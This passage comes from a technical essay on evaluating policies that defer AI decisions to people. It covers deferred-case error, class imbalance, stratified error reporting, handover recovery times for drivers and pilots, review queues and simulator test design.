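| People as accurate as the volunteers on ordinary images | 96.1% | 4 | 97.8% |
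| People as accurate as the participants | 58.4% | 42 | 97.4% |
| The model | 57.7% | 42 | 97.4% |

Errors on the deferred images increase more than tenfold between the first row and the second, yet team accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. The team error formula multiplies any change in deferred-case error by the share of cases deferred, which here is one in a hundred. A small drop in team accuracy can therefore mean that deferral has stopped working. In this example, people do hardly better on the deferred images than the model would have.

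This is why an evaluation should report deferred-case error as well as team error. An extra 38 mistakes in 10,000 images may not matter for a count of zebras, but if the 100 deferred cases were suspected tumours, the hospital would want to know that people got 42 of them wrong.

### Class balance of the deferred cases

A deferral policy also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on the task of detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition. At 90% coverage, the policies deferred about 10% of all images but 38%, 46% and 48% of those showing pneumothorax. The likely reason is that a model's confidence is lower for classes that are rare in its training data.

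Even so, the rare class can be a minority of the deferred cases. If pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in training, it made up between 12% and 16% of the deferred images, four or five times its usual share.

To produce a larger imbalance, Pesenti and colleagues removed images of one class from the training data for other tasks. In classifying galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, this raised the class's share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% under two policies and from 46% to 67% under the third. At 90% coverage, only 10% of cases are deferred, so a class that fills 90% of the deferred set must make up at least 9% of all cases. A very rare disease therefore can't reach that share, but a class that was scarce in the training data and has since become common can.

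They then tested how such an imbalance affects people. The analysis included 226 participants, who each classified 150 galaxy images after reading that a model had deferred them to a person. The instructions didn't mention the mix of classes, and nobody received feedback. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, while in each of the other two groups, 90% of the images belonged to one class. All groups' images came from the same two pools, so differences in image difficulty can't easily explain the results.

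| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | about 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate figures are consistent with the odds ratios Pesenti and colleagues report. For example, the odds of correctly classifying a non-smooth galaxy were 1.89 times as high in the balanced group as in the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies.

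People's accuracy fell on whichever class made up most of the set and tended to rise on the other, so a statistical test that weighted both classes equally found no difference between the groups. Overall accuracy still fell by 9 or 10 points, because the more common class made up 90% of the cases. Team error counts every case equally, so it would include that full drop.

These images were also easier than a typical deferred set, because Pesenti and colleagues had removed poor-quality images and those on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed. The experiment isolates the effect of class mix well, but its accuracy figures don't show how accurate people would be on everything the policy deferred.

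### Two explanations that predict opposite errors

Research on visual search describes a prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. An airport screener who sees hundreds of harmless bags becomes quicker to pass the next one and may miss a knife. The effect predicts more errors on the minority class, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies.

Pesenti and colleagues favour another explanation, the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "B" five times in a row on a multiple-choice test start to doubt themselves, because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. Participants who expected a mixture of galaxies might likewise have changed some correct answers after a long run of smooth ones. This would cause more errors on the majority class.

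The answers fit that account. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants called only about 57% of them smooth. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have called 67% smooth. Answers from the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also shifted towards an even split.

The study's more direct test is less convincing. Pesenti and colleagues looked at when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the two unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced one, switches were less often correct after longer runs of the same answer. Yet this could happen even if people judged every image independently. In the mostly smooth group, "non-smooth" answers were right only about 20% of the time, compared with about 98% for "smooth" answers. Long runs were mostly runs of "smooth", so they tended to end with a switch to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong.

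In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found a shift in the other direction among radiologists. They assembled 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and didn't tell the radiologists the proportion. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had detected 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, working without AI, detected 81% and cleared 67%. When cancer was more common, radiologists were more willing to call an image suspicious, as the prevalence effect predicts.

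The comparison isn't randomised. The original radiologists were different people, could see the women's biopsy history and were making decisions about real patients. Still, a 31-point fall in specificity is large, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the shift to the radiologists gradually noticing how common cancer was. A tendency to use both answers about equally often would explain both this result and the galaxy experiment, but two such different studies can't establish that the tendency exists.

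Until someone tests the explanations against each other, an evaluator can't assume in which class people will make more errors. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises a similar concern about radiologists who no longer see normal images, and suggests mixing some back in. This could add a lot of work. If 90 of 100 deferred cases belong to one class, restoring an even balance takes 80 more cases of the other.

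Mixing in normal cases could also relieve the strain of reading only difficult ones. In the German screening study described earlier, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. The difference suggests that the cases left after automation are harder on average, though the tag may have made radiologists read the normal cases faster.

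### Reporting error by stratum

A single deferred-case error can hide a small group of cases on which people do very badly. To find that group, an evaluator can divide the deferred cases into strata:

1. Run the model on every deferred case without showing anyone its answer, and record whether it would have been right.
2. Divide both groups by the true class, which separates missed disease from false alarms and shows the effect of an unbalanced mix.
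3. Divide the classes by severity where mistakes differ in their consequences, using grades fixed before the results come in.
4. Report the number of cases, the number of wrong or late human decisions and a confidence interval for each stratum.

Take policy B from the earlier example, which deferred 1,000 cases. People got 150 wrong and the model would have got 275 wrong. If the cases were medical scans, the report might look like this:

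| Model's answer | True condition | Cases | Human errors | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Healthy | 600 | 36 | 6% (4–8%) |
| Right | Disease | 125 | 19 | 15% (10–23%) |
| Wrong | Healthy | 175 | 45 | 26% (20–33%) |
| Wrong | Mild disease | 70 | 32 | 46% (35–57%) |
| Wrong | Severe disease | 30 | 18 | 60% (42–75%) |
| All | All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% (13–17%) |

The overall rate is 15%, but people miss 18 of the 30 hardest deferred cases, the severe ones that the model would also have missed. Those 18 misses are a small share of the team's 375 errors, so halving them would reduce team error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though it could matter more to patients than any other improvement in the table.

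Mammography studies already report parts of such a table. Bernstein and colleagues list cancers by the model's score and the radiologist's decision. In their simulated policy, the model clears low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist. This policy would miss 223 cancers among those mammograms. Radiologists had caught 141 of them in ordinary practice and missed the other 82, so only the 141 count as additional harm relative to current practice.

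The results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show why errors of different severity should have separate rows. When their radiologists read the mammograms again with AI support, the number of missed invasive cancers rose from 27 to 42 for tumours up to 15 mm across and from 36 to 42 for larger ones. A combined count would not show that most of the additional misses were small tumours.

The intervals in the example would be wider if they accounted for repeated answers from the same people. Leibig and colleagues allowed for differences between radiologists by repeatedly drawing one of the two recorded decisions for each mammogram and then resampling the mammograms. They calculated the interval from the spread of the results over 1,000 repetitions. Because each case had only two decisions and the readers were anonymous, this method captures disagreement over individual images better than lasting differences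 in skill.

Using the same answers to choose the hardest cases and to measure error would also be misleading. If the evaluator labels as hardest the cases that participants got wrong, their error rate on those cases is 100% by construction. To avoid this, the evaluator can have one group of people identify the hard cases and measure the error rate of a different group.

The stratum that matters most will usually be the smallest. With 30 severe cases, the interval runs from 42% to 75%, and narrowing it to about 10 points either side would take roughly 90 cases. Bondi and colleagues oversampled small groups. Weighting each stratum by its real share of the deferred cases then corrects the overall rate, as in the calculation of 59.6%. But the galaxy and mammogram experiments suggest that people behave differently when the mix of cases changes, and weighting can't correct for that. It is safer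 to give each participant a list with the same mix as the real deferred set, vary the severe cases between lists, and recruit more participants until the severe stratum is large enough.

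## Measuring how long people take to recover and respond

Deferred-case error includes late decisions as well as wrong ones, so an evaluator also has to time people. A pilot may run out of time while working out the right response, and a post may miss its deadline because forty others are ahead of it in the moderator's queue.

Takeover time runs from the handover signal to the person's first control action. Recovery time runs from the same signal until the person has the situation correctly under control, and it is the interval to compare with the time budget. Most research on handovers reports takeover time, which is easier to record because a sensor on the steering wheel or control column is enough.

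### Timing each stage of a handover

Someone who takes over has to notice the signal, act, understand what has gone wrong and bring the situation under control. These don't always happen in that order, since a driver may brake before knowing why. Each stage needs its own stopping point for the clock:

| Stage | Driver | Pilot | Reviewer at a desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the handover | First look at the road | First look at the alert | Opening the case |
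| First control action | Steering by 2° or pressing the brake by 10% | First input on the column or throttle | First entry on the case |
| Understanding the situation | First mirror check before changing lane | Correctly naming the failed sensor | Recording the correct reason |
| Stable control | Lane change finished | Speed and attitude back within limits and staying there | Correct final decision |

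The driving measures come from 71 studies that Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. The other two columns list the nearest equivalents for pilots and reviewers.

Understanding is the hardest stage to time because no sensor records it. A driver can glance at the mirror without noticing the car in the next lane. An evaluator can ask pilots to call out the fault as soon as they identify it, or wait for an action that makes sense only if they have understood it, such as switching to the working airspeed source. The second method is better when such an action exists, because talking takes some attention away from flying.

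Cao and colleagues found ten different definitions of the first control action. In one study, timing stopped when the steering wheel had turned by 0.25°, and in another when it had turned by 10°. In 30 of the 71 studies, timing stopped when the driver switched the automation off, which may happen before any steering or braking. Takeover times from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same stopping point.

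Drivers can take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first action. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator at 70 mph needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, according to the *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project. A driver can avoid a crash well before steering that smoothly, so the definition of recovery should match the danger. If the danger is a stationary car ahead, timing should end when the driver is safely past it or has stopped behind it.

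### Comparing the whole distribution with the time budget

An average recovery time doesn't show how many people recover in time. Suppose ten pilots test each of two alerts, with a time budget of 7 seconds:

| Alert | Recovery times (seconds) | Mean | Median | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9, 15 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 80% |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100% |

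Alert X has the better mean and median times, but two of its ten pilots respond too late. Alerts should be compared by the share of pilots who respond within the time budget.

Real takeover times look more like those for alert X, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been reading a newspaper were slower and more variable. A time budget equal to the median would leave half of the drivers late. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton asks designers to allow for the full range of response times.

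The time budget varies between cases. A car travelling at 100 km/h reaches an obstacle 194 metres ahead in 7 seconds, but at 130 km/h it takes only 5.4 seconds. The evaluator should therefore compare each recovery time with the budget for that case and count how many exceed it.

People also respond more slowly when they have more time. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made a simulated car drift off course without any alert. For every extra second the car would have taken to leave the road, drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer before taking over, so they had only about 0.36 seconds more left when they acted.

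An evaluator can't measure recovery with a 15-second time budget and infer how many people would have met a 5-second one, because some of those who took 6 seconds would have hurried with only 5. The test should use the time budgets people will have in service, including the shortest likely ones.

### People who never recover during the run

Some people will not have recovered when a test run ends. Their recovery times are right-censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that each time is longer than the run. Mole and colleagues, for example, ended every trial after 15 seconds, and in about 14% of the trials they analysed, the driver had not yet taken over. These were generally mild failures, with the car drifting slowly.

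Leaving such runs out makes people look faster than they are. Entering the length of the run as the recovery time has the same effect on the mean, though less strongly. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each run for as long as it lasted. If $d_i$ people recover at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ people were still unrecovered and under observation just before it, the estimated share who have not recovered by time $t$ is

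$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose ten pilots each do one run of up to 20 seconds. Six recover, after 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 seconds. A software fault stops two runs at 7 seconds, before the pilot has recovered, and the last two have not recovered after 20 seconds. The first four recoveries reduce the unrecovered share from 100% to 60%. Four pilots are under observation just before 9 seconds, so the recovery at 9 seconds multiplies the share by 3/4, giving 45%. The recovery at 12 seconds multiplies it by 2/3, giving 30%.

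An estimated 55% of pilots recover within a time budget of 10 seconds. If the evaluator dropped the four unfinished runs, the estimate would rise to five out of six, or 83%.

Only the two runs that stopped at 7 seconds are a problem here, because we can't tell whether those pilots would have recovered within the 10-second budget. The two pilots who had not recovered after 20 seconds can be counted as late without any statistical method. If every run lasts at least as long as the budget, the share of pilots who recover in time can be found by counting. Longer runs are better where possible, because they show whether the late pilots needed 11 seconds or a minute.

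The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that the runs cut short would have gone like those that continued. That is reasonable if a random software fault ended the run, but wrong if an instructor stopped it because the pilot was losing control. A run stopped for that reason should count as a failure. A run that ends in a crash should too, because the pilot can no longer recover.

### Policies A and B with a deadline

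Late answers can change which policy is better. In the original example, policy A's team error was 4.8% and policy B's was 3.75%, with every answer arriving in time. Write $w$ for the share of deferred cases that people answer wrongly, which is 30% for A and 15% for B, and $q$ for the share that they answer in time. If lateness and accuracy are independent, an answer is both right and in time with probability $q(1-w)$, so

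$$\text{deferred-case error} = 1-q\,(1-w).$$

Suppose people answer 80% of the deferred cases in time under both policies. B is still ahead, but A overtakes it if A warns people earlier and 95% of its answers arrive in time:

| Policy | Answered in time | Deferred-case error | Human errors | Model errors | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 44% | 440 | 180 | 6.2% |
| B | 80% | 32% | 320 | 225 | 5.45% |
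| A with earlier warning | 95% | 33.5% | 335 | 180 | 5.15% |

The two policies tie when A gets about 91% of its answers in time. The earlier warning doesn't change A's risk–coverage curve. B would be ahead again, at 4.2%, if it could give the same early warning. It therefore matters whether the extra time comes from the policy itself or from an alert that any policy could use.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a hard case is likely to make people both slow and wrong. If every late answer would have been wrong anyway, lateness adds fewer errors. If every late answer would have been right, it adds more. The limits are:

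| Policy | Lowest possible team error | With independence | Highest possible team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| B | 4.25% | 5.45% | 5.75% |
| A with earlier warning | 4.8% | 5.15% | 5.3% |

B could therefore still beat A with the earlier warning if most of B's late answers were also wrong. A trial avoids this problem by recording the time and correctness of each answer together and counting the cases where the answer was late or wrong.

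Earlier warnings also have drawbacks. A policy that alerts the pilot at the first small difference between two airspeed readings will also alert him to differences that would have disappeared by themselves. These unnecessary alerts lower coverage, and people who receive many of them may stop responding to alerts promptly.

### Takeover times in driving studies

Most evidence on takeover comes from cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. A meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and others (2019) covered 129 studies, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

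The range is so wide that 2.72 seconds is of little use as a design figure. It is an average of averages, so individual drivers vary even more, and it combines urgent and relaxed handovers, different alerts and different definitions of the first action. It is also a takeover time, so it excludes the manoeuvre that follows.

Researchers recommend budgets that are much longer than the takeover times. Liang and colleagues list recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds, and drivers in those studies had an average of 6 seconds left after taking over. Researchers often use 7 seconds in experiments, although some of them concluded that it was too short.

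Cars already on the road may give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One gave the driver an average of 0.56 seconds' warning before it left the lane, and the other gave 0.47 seconds. Both are shorter than the shortest average takeover time of any study in the meta-analysis. With so little warning, hardly anyone would recover in time, and a better driver would make little difference.

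*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, late 2025) reports a simulator experiment on the time drivers have left after taking over. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead. The experimenters varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did until the alert sounded. Every driver avoided the crash. Drivers who had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over braked less sharply, kept a larger safety margin and felt less at risk than those with less time left.

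Liang and colleagues conclude that a system should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. But the time budget was always 7 seconds, so the drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left were those who had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been more skilled or faced lighter traffic. The experiment shows that quick takeovers went better in this setting, but the researchers would have had to vary the budget to show that slower drivers would do better with more time.

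The drivers' stated preferences are more direct evidence. After each handover they said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more. The fitted line was

$$\text{preferred budget} = 0.86 \times \text{takeover time} + 6.14 \text{ seconds}.$$

A driver who takes over in 2 seconds would like a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes 5 seconds would like 10.4. These preferences are about comfort, since no driver crashed with a 7-second budget. No driver tried the proposed system, so its effect on safety is unknown.

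### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver can reach the brake quickly but press it too gently, too hard or for the wrong reason. Short time budgets make this more likely because, as Liang and colleagues explain in their review, drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact. The review describes an experiment by Gold and others (2013) in which drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second one. Judged on takeover time alone, the 5-second group did better, but the researchers recommended a budget of at least 7 seconds.

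*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) mentions the fatal case of Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose pilot instinctively pulled back on the controls when the aircraft approached a stall before landing. Pulling back raises the nose and makes a stall worse. He would have scored very well on takeover time despite responding in the wrong way.

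Distraction can also affect the response itself. In an experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers doing a listening task took over with about 0.1 seconds less margin than undistracted drivers. They also turned the wheel about 12% less than undistracted drivers who took over at an equally critical moment. Takeover time alone would have shown the small delay but not the weaker steering.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) uses records from ordinary roads to study what happens after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assisted steering and speed control, and analysed the 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car. These systems require the driver to watch the road, and many drivers took over without being asked. Since there was often no request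 to measure from, Wang and Zhou measured from the moment the assistance switched off.

The researchers tracked each car's time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The median time to resolve the conflict was 2.11 seconds, and an estimated 75.5% of drivers had resolved it within 5 seconds.

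The 78.5% sounds more alarming than it is. Let $s$ be the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. The time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right) = -1+\frac{s\,b}{c^2},$$

so it starts to rise only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. Steady braking at half that rate is enough to avoid a collision. With a gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second, the driver needs to slow by just over 1.25 metres per second squared to avoid hitting the car ahead, but the time to collision keeps falling unless he slows by more than 2.5. A driver who brakes at a steady 2 will stop closing the gap with 15 metres to spare, even though his time to collision falls slightly at first.

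Drivers' peak braking was generally stronger than they needed to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou also couldn't observe what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on, so their data can't show that the takeovers made matters worse. The first press of the brake is still a poor endpoint for timing recovery, because the time to collision, averaged over the cases with braking, reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance had switched off.

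The resolution times depend on how Wang and Zhou defined a resolved conflict. The gap had to have stopped closing, or the time to collision had to be back to its earlier level, for at least one second. That earlier level could itself have been unsafe. They used the Kaplan–Meier method to handle cases where observation ended early, for example because the sensors lost the car ahead. If sensors lose the car more often in dangerous situations, the 75.5% is too optimistic.

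### Startled pilots

A cockpit handover may come with a loud alarm or a sudden movement of the aircraft. Psychologists distinguish startle, the involuntary physical and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense event, from surprise, which occurs when what people perceive doesn't match what they expect. Lightning in a forecast storm can startle a pilot with little surprise, and a display that quietly goes blank can be surprising but not startling.

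Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested both reactions in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. In a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a false stall warning, a lightning strike and a blank main display, as well as a normal take-off and a normal landing. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

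For each additional point of startle, people responded to the digits 49 milliseconds more slowly (95% interval roughly 15 to 83). The difference between the lowest and highest ratings was about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no separate effect.

The pilots had instructions to put flying first, so these delays reflect how much attention they had to spare, not how long they took to recover. A pilot might respond to the digits slowly because he was concentrating on the aircraft, as instructed. Landman and colleagues' 2017 simulator experiment, described in the next section, tested stall recovery itself.

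The situation slowed pilots' answers more than startle did. At equal ratings for startle and surprise, pilots answered 257 milliseconds more slowly during the engine failure than during the normal take-off, a larger difference than moving from the lowest to the highest startle rating would make. In the three scenarios where pilots had to correct the aircraft by hand, the slowing lasted throughout the 28 seconds that the researchers measured. It faded quickly after the lightning strike and the display failure, which required no correction.

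The result for surprise is weak evidence that surprise does no harm. The analysis removed all average differences between the scenarios, although the more surprising scenarios tended to slow pilots more. There were only eight scenarios, and they also differed in workload, so it is unclear whether surprise or workload caused the extra delay. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator and that something would probably go wrong, so both reactions were probably milder than in a real emergency.

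Older laboratory studies suggest the effects last longer. According to Diarra and colleagues, a startling event impairs information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. It disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. Chen and colleagues stopped measuring after 28 seconds, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the longer figures.

If the laboratory figures apply to pilots, a pilot who has a few seconds to respond must do so while still impaired. His slower thinking may still be fast enough, especially if the response is well practised. A test should include the startling features of a real handover, such as the alarm at full volume, and continue for at least a minute after the signal. Otherwise it may miss a pilot who makes the right first move and then misreads the instruments.

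### Queues at a review desk

At a review desk, people may spend only a few minutes on a case, but the case may wait much longer before anyone opens it. Response time should be measured from when the model defers the case, so that it includes the wait.

Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, or one every 5 minutes on average. Cases arrive at random, the time needed for each also varies at random, and the reviewer takes them in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from deferral to decision is

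$$\frac{60}{12-\lambda}\ \text{minutes},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of cases that arrive per hour. The share of cases that take longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-(12-\lambda)t}$. With a deadline of one hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Later than one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 1.8% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 13.5% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 36.8% |
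| 11.5 | 120 minutes | 60.7% |

Going from 10 arrivals an hour to 11 doubles the average time, even though the reviewer works just as fast. The queue grows because arrivals come in bursts, and a reviewer who is busy 92% of the time has little time to catch up between them.

A small change to the deferral threshold can therefore raise team error substantially. Suppose policy B handles 100 cases an hour and defers 10 of them. With the one-hour deadline, 86.5% of the reviewer's answers arrive in time. If accuracy doesn't depend on the wait, deferred-case error is 26.5% and team error is 4.9%. Now lower coverage from 90% to 89%, so that 11 cases an hour go to the reviewer. Only 63.2% of the answers arrive in time, and deferred-case error rises to 46.3%. Even if the model would have got all the extra deferred cases wrong, team error would rise to 6.3%. The risk–coverage curve would show an improvement,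 because selective risk would fall from 2.5% to 1.4%.

These are long-run averages. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue and receives 11 cases an hour won't reach an average of 60 minutes within one shift, because the backlog takes days to build up. Arrivals also vary with the time of day, which can make the busiest hours worse than the formula predicts. An evaluator with records can avoid both problems by replaying the cases in the order they arrived, with their actual review times, and counting the late ones.

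A deferral policy can also take the queue into account. In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues derived the best rule for this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* Their system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer from the model, each deferral and each period a case spends in the queue. Deferring a case also makes later cases wait longer, so the full penalty for deferral includes that extra waiting. The best policy defers a case whenever the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the full penalty for deferral. The penalty for deferral rises as the backlog grows, so the policy defers less.

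In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each period of waiting. A case arrives in every period, and the experts finish a case in 35% of periods. With these values, the best policy never defers an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. This limit falls as the queue fills.

Their method learns how often the model is right at each level of confidence from the experts' answers, which arrive only for deferred cases and only after the wait. They tested it on simulated queues built from mathematics and medical questions. When the experts couldn't keep up, it generally did much better than methods that ignored the backlog. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts answered at once.

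The study assumes that experts are always right and that difficult questions take no longer to review than easy ones. Saketos and colleagues suggest that low-confidence cases may take longer. If so, the queue will grow faster than the model predicts. The study also assigns the same penalty to every period of waiting, whereas a case with a time budget loses most of its value when the budget runs out. A policy for such cases would need to account for how long each one can wait, and might do better not to defer a case that the reviewer could answer correctly but not in time.

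## Testing handover in simulators for safety-critical work

Dangerous handovers happen too rarely in service to study there, and staging them on real flights would put people at risk. Suppose a policy hands a pilot two conflicting airspeed readings once in 50,000 flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have one such handover every 50 days and need about four years to collect 30, each in different weather and at a different height. In a simulator, 30 pilots can face the same failure at the same point of the same approach within a few weeks, and a pilot who makes a mistake is not hurt. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International gives the same two reasons for using driving simulators: researchers can repeat an experiment exactly and study dangerous situations safely.

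### Designing the test

Evaluators should draw the test scenarios from the policy's own deferrals, which they can collect by running the policy on recorded or simulated flights and listing every handover. An instructor inventing scenarios might choose sudden, obvious failures, while the policy might mostly hand over during slow sensor drifts that are harder to recognise. If the pilot is also supposed to catch failures that the model misses, the test should include some of those.

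Each scenario needs its own time budget. For the airspeed failure, this could be the time until the aircraft becomes too slow to recover at that height. To compare two policies, the evaluator should start the same failure at the same moment and let each policy determine when to alert the pilot, because the time this leaves the pilot is part of the policy's result.

The pilot shouldn't be able to predict the handover. In Liang and colleagues' driving experiment, the request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. Drivers can't predict the exact second, but one who has waited 45 seconds knows that the request will come within the next 15. Expecting the request probably helps. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers took over 0.54 seconds sooner on average when they could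 anticipate the request, though at most five studies had tested this.

Long uneventful stretches make the handover harder to predict and give operators' attention time to drift. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people monitored simulated ships for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The length of the wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is reassuring for tests with short waits, although 30 minutes is much shorter than a working shift.

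False alarms matter for a different reason. If every alert in the test is genuine, the best strategy is to act at once without checking, and a pilot who does that in service will sometimes disturb a perfectly safe flight. A policy that hands over four times unnecessarily for every genuine failure should do the same in the simulator. A session for the airspeed policy might include these runs, in a different order for each pilot:

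| Run | What happens | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | Normal flight for 35 minutes | Unnecessary interventions |
| False alarm | The policy alerts the pilot, but the readings agree again after 3 seconds | Whether the pilot checks before acting, and any speed or height lost |
| Genuine handover | One sensor fails on approach, with a time budget of 8 seconds | Recovery time, lowest speed and height lost |
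| Missed failure | One sensor fails and the policy doesn't hand over | Whether the pilot notices, and how much margin is left |

A full session would contain more uneventful runs and false alarms than genuine handovers.

The last column includes safety margins because, as the driving studies showed, a quick takeover can still be a poor one. Autonomous Vehicle International describes an experiment that compared returning control to the driver all at once with returning it while the steering wheel kept gently guiding the driver along the lane. Takeover times didn't differ, but drivers with the guiding wheel swerved less and kept a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. But they also left less room at the side when passing it, so the evaluator has to decide which margins matter most before seeing the results.

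An evaluator can also score how people go about the task. *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation safety agency, tested forty KLM pilots with unexpected events in airline simulators. It scored them using behavioural markers, which are observable signs of good practice. Pilots who applied a technique for managing startle were better at collecting information after the event. A pilot who reaches the right answer by luck, without collecting information, may not be as lucky in the next emergency.

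### Pilots who knew a stall was coming and pilots who didn't

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured how much an announcement helps pilots recover from a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must push the nose down to recover. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of nearly 7,000 flying hours, recovered from the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once after an announcement and once by surprise. Half of them had the announced stall first.

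The pilots believed that the session had two parts, one on stalls and one on the illusions of movement that pilots can experience in flight. The first part was real and gave them a briefing and practice on eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. The second part was a cover story to preserve the surprise, supported by a questionnaire about such illusions that the pilots filled in beforehand.

For the announced stall, the pilots knew it would come as they crossed a landmark after three minutes. For the surprise stall, the experimenters asked them to climb at the landmark and notice how it felt. Just before they got there, the experimenters asked them to rate their sickness on a scale mounted beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. This stall began about five seconds before the landmark. In both conditions, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in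 five seconds, while the simulator quietly adjusted the trim to raise the nose.

Landman and colleagues scored four steps from the recovery procedure recommended by the US aviation regulator:

| Recovery step | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before other large inputs | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
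| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

All four differences were statistically significant. On average, pilots followed 2.3 of the 4 steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't. No pilot followed more steps when surprised.

Yet every pilot recovered safely both times, so scoring only the final result would have shown no difference, and scoring the total recovery time would have shown only a small one. Surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, but they completed the rest of the recovery about a second faster, so the whole event lasted 26.0 seconds instead of 24.9.

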